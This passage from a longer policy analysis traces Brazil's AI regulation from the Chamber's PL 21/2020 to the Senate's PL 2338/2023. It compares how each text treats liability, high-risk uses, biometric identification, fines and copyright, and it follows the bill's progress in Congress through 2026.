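Before Canziani rewrote the bill, Data Privacy Brasil had criticised the 2020 draft as too reliant on principles and too weak to coerce anyone. It accepted that purely prescriptive regulation had often failed, and wanted to combine principles with prescriptive rules. One such rule would require an impact report before anyone used a high-risk system. Developers would prepare the report together with the people affected. Canziani's rewrite instead removed the report.

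Salomão, Leme and colleagues also examined the 2020 draft in the FGV research network's *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*. They concluded that the draft's duties were legally binding but that it set no penalty for ignoring them. They compared it with article 71 of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, under which a company that used a banned practice could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

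The contrast grew after the rewrite. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to require risk management, checks on training data and human oversight for high-risk systems. Its high-risk list included remote face identification, credit scoring and recruitment, so it covered all three cases above. The Chamber text would not have automatically classed any of these systems as high-risk.

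The bill required regulators to act in proportion to risk, an approach Canziani credited to the European Union, but, as ICNL's lawyers objected, it did not specify how to measure risk. The lawyers suggested factors such as the degree of human control, the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and how easily someone could detect and repair it. Without such a list, two regulators could have reached opposite conclusions about the same hiring software.

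Silva and colleagues noted that the European proposal had 44 definitions and the Chamber text had one. Counting definitions is a crude test, but it mattered that Canziani's version dropped the 2020 draft's definitions of development and operation agents, because it made liability depend on each agent's participation. ICNL's lawyers complained that nobody could tell who counted as an agent.

Some critics wanted to go further than the Commission. Coalizão Direitos na Rede called for bans on face recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. Commenting on the three pending bills, Derechos Digitales (2022), a Latin American digital rights organisation based in Chile, argued that a general AI law that ignored face recognition could make the technology look legitimate while Brazilian courts and legislatures were still debating it.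 The organisation suggested that Congress either explicitly exclude such systems from the law or set specific limits on them.

On liability, Europe gives the critics less support. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave injured people no right to compensation. The liability directive the Commission proposed in September 2022 would have made fault easier to prove, by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence. But it kept fault-based liability, so it did not address harm without fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

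The critics disagreed about who should enforce a stronger law. Coalizão Direitos na Rede observed that the Chamber text would have given a regulator nothing to inspect, since it contained no specific obligations. But it questioned whether Brazil should keep creating a new authority for each new technology. Data Privacy Brasil wanted a council of government, business, civil society and academia to coordinate the existing sector regulators. This was fairly close to the sector-based model that the industry associations defended, except that companies would have had compulsory duties.

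Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at FGV, criticised the sector model more bluntly. In *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, she said the bill would have left "only the industry regulating itself". This is somewhat overstated, because sector regulators would have had a duty to monitor risk.

The bill's opponents wanted to keep parts of it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede praised Canziani for adding protections for competition. It also asked the jurists to keep the copyright exception for training data, at least for research and innovation, and to extend it to images. It gave the example of an immunologist who had trained a model on photographs of parasites so that ordinary laboratories could detect Chagas disease, and who might have needed permission from every photographer without such an exception.

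### Was the vote premature?

Salomão and colleagues considered the urgency procedure incompatible with the public debate the subject required. Writing before Canziani's substitute existed, they asked for more hearings, consultations and a working group. They noted that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before it published its proposal, including 352 from businesses and their associations and 406 from individual citizens. Paulo Rená of IRIS later criticized the Chamber by quoting Brazil's own AI strategy, which called for regulation developed "with sufficient time" for interested parties to work out principles and good practices.

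The Chamber did hold hearings, and critics such as Bruno Bioni took part. On 30 August 2021, Rony Vainzof, representing the São Paulo industry federation FIESP, proposed that a public authority recognise companies' codes of conduct and that accredited outside bodies check compliance. That would have been stricter than the self-regulation in the bill that passed.

These hearings don't fully answer the complaint, because witnesses were discussing the 2020 draft, which contained neither the fault-based default nor "mitigation". ABES and its allies welcomed the substitute after the hearings, a day before the vote. If the committee had held another hearing, on the substitute itself, someone might have asked what "effective participation" would mean for a consumer with three companies to sue.

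Most of those who thought the vote was premature still wanted a law. Salomão and colleagues found that the debate lacked maturity and even minimal consensus, yet they had "no doubt" that Brazil needed to legislate on AI. The clearest opponent of any AI law was Fenainfo, the IT federation that Rafael Sebben represented at the July hearing.

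## How the Senate replaced the bill with PL 2338/2023

On the day the Chamber text arrived, the Senate's leadership joined it to the AI bills already pending there, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020). Senators then examined all the bills together and never voted separately on the Chamber text.

The two Senate bills were even shorter than the Chamber text. PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, had seven articles. It limited AI systems to assisting human decisions and made whoever supervised a system liable for the damage it caused. The rejected job applicant would have known whom to sue, but the supervisor might have been a recruiter with no control over how the developer built the software.

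PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had six articles, mostly objectives and general requirements for AI systems. Senators proposed 17 amendments. In one, Paulo Paim called for a study of the effect on jobs before anyone used AI in public or consumer services.

### The commission of jurists

On 17 February 2022, two weeks after the Chamber text arrived, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a substitute for the three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil was also a member.

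The commission held public hearings and an international seminar, collected written submissions and surveyed the authorities responsible for AI in 31 OECD countries. Its report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), is about 900 pages long. It opens with a memorandum to Pacheco, dated 6 December 2022, and the draft bill.

In their memorandum, the jurists argued for a different kind of law, one that would give rights to the people whom AI already affects, for instance when they apply for credit or public benefits. It would also set up inspection and supervision, which the jurists thought would make the rules more predictable for companies. They did not criticize the Chamber text or explain why they kept so little of it. They did point out that Brazil's 2014 internet law and the LGPD had won respect partly because the public helped to shape them, which few people could have said of the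 Chamber text.

The jurists also rejected the business associations' view that Brazil had to choose between protecting rights and developing its economy, but they treated this as a premise and gave no evidence for it. A compulsory assessment costs the company that must carry it out. The jurists might still have been right about the economy as a whole, if clear duties reduced lawsuits or made customers more willing to use AI.

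Their draft differed from the Chamber text on nearly every disputed point. It gave everyone a right to information about AI systems. People significantly affected by a decision could also contest it and have a human intervene, even if the decision was only partly automated, such as one a recruiter had signed off on. The draft banned some uses, such as universal social scores that determine access to services. It allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if Congress passed a specific law on it. Companies would have had to assess the impact of high-risk systems, and a public database would have held the assessments.

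The jurists proposed strict liability for suppliers and operators of high-risk systems. For all other systems, the court would presume that the company was at fault unless it proved that it had taken care. The job applicant would have benefited most, because the draft listed recruitment as high-risk, so she could have won even if the developer had been careful.

But the jurists kept the Chamber text's wording on proportional liability, which had been awkward for consumers. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable only in proportion to their participation in the damage. The memorandum also promises victims full compensation but doesn't explain how they would get it if one of three companies couldn't pay its share.

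### Gomes's reasons for starting from another bill

In May 2023 Pacheco introduced the draft, with few changes, under his own name as PL 2338/2023. In August the Senate created the CTIA, a temporary committee of 13 members, to examine the bill alongside the older ones. Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee and appointed Eduardo Gomes, of the right-wing Liberal Party, as rapporteur. The vice-chair was Marcos Pontes, who had been science minister when the government launched its AI strategy.

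By June 2024 the committee had ten bills before it, including proposals on deepfakes in advertising and on the images of dead people. In a report attached to the committee's agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), Gomes explained that he chose PL 2338 because he considered it the most comprehensive, as it combined principles with specific rules. PL 21/2020 and four others were essentially bills of principles, and he thought PL 2338 already covered most of what they contained.

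So Gomes treated the Chamber text as incomplete rather than wrong. This was tactful, and accurate about the principles, since nearly every bill called for transparent, safe and non-discriminatory AI. But PL 2338 went against some definite choices in the Chamber text, such as the fault-based default and the wide copyright exception. In his report, Gomes mentions only "some variation" in the legislative options.

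Several of the Chamber text's ideas did survive in PL 2338:

- codes of good practice that count in a company's favour;
- regulatory sandboxes;
- a role for sector regulators;
- protection for trade secrets when people ask for explanations.

Gomes also kept the constitutional reasoning behind article 9 of the Chamber text. He wrote that AI was essentially an application of informatics, and so a matter for federal legislation.

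Valentim's rule that AI should only assist human decisions was dropped. Gomes objected that engineers build many systems to work without supervision. A digital camera adjusts its own settings for people who know nothing about photography, and protection systems on an electricity network have to react faster than any person could.

### Where the CTIA softened the jurists' draft

The largest retreat was on liability. Gomes dropped the jurists' two rules and left AI under the Civil Code and the Consumer Code. He argued that many AI systems were already part of everyday life and that the codes had proved adequate for them. His report's examples include spellcheckers, spam filters and computer games. The jurists had not proposed strict liability for any of these, so the examples do little to justify removing it for hiring software. The jurists' hearings would have supported him better, since Fernandes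 reported that many speakers there thought existing law sufficient.

He also reduced the number of biometric systems on the high-risk list, arguing that mass use had shown they were generally incapable of significant harm. That is plausible for a banking app that compares a customer's face with a stored photo, but much less so for street cameras that search a crowd for wanted people. The jurists had singled out such cameras as dangerous after reading the submissions they received.

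Other changes moved PL 2338 closer to what business had asked for in 2021 and 2022. Gomes strengthened the sector regulators and gave self-regulation a larger role. He promised lighter criteria for start-ups and small companies. He also excused companies from human review of a decision when the review would take disproportionate effort, as long as they found another effective way to reconsider the decision.

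Although the committee weakened the draft, Gomes also added rules for general-purpose and generative AI, compulsory marking of synthetic content and a section on protecting workers. SEESP (2024), an analysis by the São Paulo engineers' union, credited his version of 28 November with improving the provisions on labour rights.

### Industry objections and Gomes's replies

Business groups complained mainly that the new bill would cost too much and that companies could not predict how it would apply to them. ABES and its allies wanted an analysis of the bill's effects on each sector before any vote. The business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) later argued that the bill, though intended to provide predictability, might do the opposite if the Chamber passed it unchanged.

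Companies might worry about the regulator's power to update the list of high-risk systems. If a start-up signs its first customers for software that is not on the list, and the regulator adds that kind of software a year later, the start-up must carry out an impact assessment that it never priced into its contracts. Viana proposed removing this power so that only Congress could change the list.

Gomes refused, because new uses of AI appeared too quickly for legislation to keep up. Canziani had also reasoned from the speed of technological change, but had concluded that regulators should make fewer specific rules. Gomes's conclusion seems better, because if Congress is too slow to foresee new uses, somebody else needs the power to deal with them. Gomes could have met part of the objection by giving companies a fixed period to adapt whenever the list changed.

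Viana also wanted to take credit scoring off the list. Gomes replied in June 2024 that credit scoring undeniably had serious consequences for the people concerned and should stay. Pontes proposed a complete alternative of 22 articles, which would have measured risk by the probability and severity of harm, but Gomes accepted only its principles.

The committee also heard directly from industry. On 3 July 2024, representatives of Google, the banking federation Febraban and the e-commerce chamber câmara-e.net spoke at the same hearing as the musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. In September, the committee held a hearing on self-regulation, with speakers from the national industry confederation and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association.

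### The vote of December 2024

Viana postponed the committee vote he had planned for July, as Brasil de Fato reported. Senator Marcos Rogério, from Gomes's party, had formally asked for a delay. The number of amendments to PL 2338 rose from six in early June to 198 in December.

A deal between the government and the opposition allowed the committee to approve the bill on 5 December, without recording individual votes. The parties had been arguing over passages that required AI systems to respect "information integrity" and to counter disinformation, and Gomes removed some of them, according to Brasil de Fato. The final text also left social media recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list. In June, Gomes had listed them among the systems needing greater care because they could skew political debate.

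Five days later the bill reached the floor. Gomes recommended rejecting every pending floor amendment, and the parties withdrew their requests for separate votes. The Senate's record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), lists four senators against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Jornal Empresas & Negócios wrongly called the vote unanimous.

The Senate's approval of PL 2338/2023 made seven other bills moot (*prejudicados*), including PL 21/2020, because the Senate had now decided the same subject through a different bill. The Senate's archive received PL 21/2020's file at 9.50 that evening.

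### The two texts compared

| | Chamber text (2021) | PL 2338 as the Senate approved it (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | To know of direct contact with AI and who operates it; general criteria if there is a relevant risk | Prior information and non-discrimination; for high-risk systems, also an explanation, a challenge and human review |
| Banned uses | None | Autonomous weapons, predicting who will commit crimes, abusive social scoring by the state and others |
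| High-risk uses | No list | List that includes recruitment, medical diagnosis and access to essential services |
| Impact assessment | None for companies | Compulsory for high-risk systems, with public conclusions |
| Liability | Fault-based unless a statute provides otherwise; special rules for consumers and public bodies | Civil Code and Consumer Code, with help for victims on proof |
| Regulator | Sector bodies | Sector bodies, coordinated by the data protection authority |
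| Fines | None | Up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, with a cap of R$50 million per violation |
| Copyright | Exception for AI training that does not affect normal exploitation | Exception for research, journalism, libraries and similar bodies; payment for commercial use |

The job applicant gains most from the change. Under Gomes's June 2024 version, she could have demanded an explanation covering the data behind her ranking, the source of that data, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weight. That version also defined discrimination by "purpose or effect", so it would have covered an employer that meant no harm but used software trained on biased hiring records. Neither version of PL 21/2020 clearly dealt with that case.

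Her claim for compensation is less secure under the approved text than under the jurists' draft. The judge must reverse the burden of proof when a system's workings make the case excessively hard for the victim to prove. The developer would then need evidence to win, but she might still lose if it proved that it had tested the software properly. Her best hope would be strict liability, which a judge could apply to hiring software because judges must consider a system's autonomy and risk when they choose the liability rule.

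The Senate's bill would do little to protect the man whom police arrested after a false face match. It bans real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that include carrying out arrest warrants. A camera system that searches a crowd for people with outstanding warrants would fit that exception. Vilela, a columnist for the newspaper BSB Capital, cited autonomous weapons and crime prediction as examples of what the bill prohibits, and those bans are firmer.

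The fines are a clear improvement on the earlier bill, which had none, but they would be small for the largest companies. For a company with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue, a 2% fine would be R$200 million, but the cap reduces it to R$50 million, or 0.5% of that revenue. The European Commission's 2021 proposal instead used whichever of its two limits was higher.

On copyright, the Senate nearly reversed the Chamber's position. A commercial developer could no longer justify training a model on a newspaper's archive by arguing that subscriptions had not suffered. It would have to disclose its use of protected works and pay for them, and the newspaper could refuse to let its archive be used. If he worked for a research institution, the immunologist with photographs of parasites would probably have kept an exception, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede had wanted.

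### Why the final word moved to the Senate

Under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that passes one house goes to the other for review. If the reviewing house approves it unchanged, it goes to the president. If the reviewing house rejects it, Congress archives it. If the reviewing house amends it, it returns to the first house, which accepts or rejects the amendments.

PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber of Deputies, so if senators had adopted the jurists' entire draft as a substitute for its text, the bill would have gone back to the deputies. They could then have rejected the substitute and sent Canziani's text to the president, even though the Senate had spent almost three years replacing it.

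Unlike PL 21/2020, PL 2338 began in the Senate, so if deputies rewrite it, senators can restore their own version and send that to the president. For example, if the Chamber deletes the requirement to pay rights holders, the Senate can reject the deletion and send the requirement to the president, who may still veto it. The Chamber's strongest remaining options are to reject the bill outright or delay it.

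Gomes did not mention this advantage when he explained his choice of bill. Any bill that began in the Senate, including Valentim's PL 5051/2019, would have had the same effect, so the procedure doesn't explain why Pacheco introduced a new one. The procedure helps explain why the Chamber's leaders later wanted an agreement with the Senate before they voted.

### PL 2338 in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Deputies formed a special committee, which elected Canziani as its chair. This gave Canziani considerable influence over the committee's schedule and debates, but the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party, was responsible for proposing a new text.

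The committee took much longer over its hearings than the Chamber had in 2021. It held 12 between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Its work programme, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), gave Ribeiro until 25 November to write the report and scheduled the debate and vote for November and December. The day before that deadline, members were still holding a seminar in Fortaleza, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for the committee in *Informação Técnica*.

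The federal government proposed a companion bill to create the national system of AI regulation and governance, the network of regulators that PL 2338 relies on. Only the president may propose laws that organise federal agencies, so without the companion bill, a company could have challenged the Senate's provisions on the regulator in court.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, attributed the delay to Ribeiro's unfinished report, other business blocking the floor agenda, and continuing talks with the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to comply with the electoral court's strict AI rules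 for the campaign.

Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 5 November, after the elections, Caldero wrote in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) that PL 2338 was still in the Chamber and included the requirement that AI developers pay rights holders.

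It is too early to tell whether deputies will return to ideas from PL 21/2020. Ribeiro's report was unfinished when Motta postponed the vote, so there was no final Chamber version to compare with Canziani's. Gomes had already restored much of the older bill's reliance on sector regulators and self-regulation, so deputies would have to remove the central coordinator, the compulsory assessments or the fines to return to it in substance. They don't have to decide before the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from being archived at the end of each legislature.
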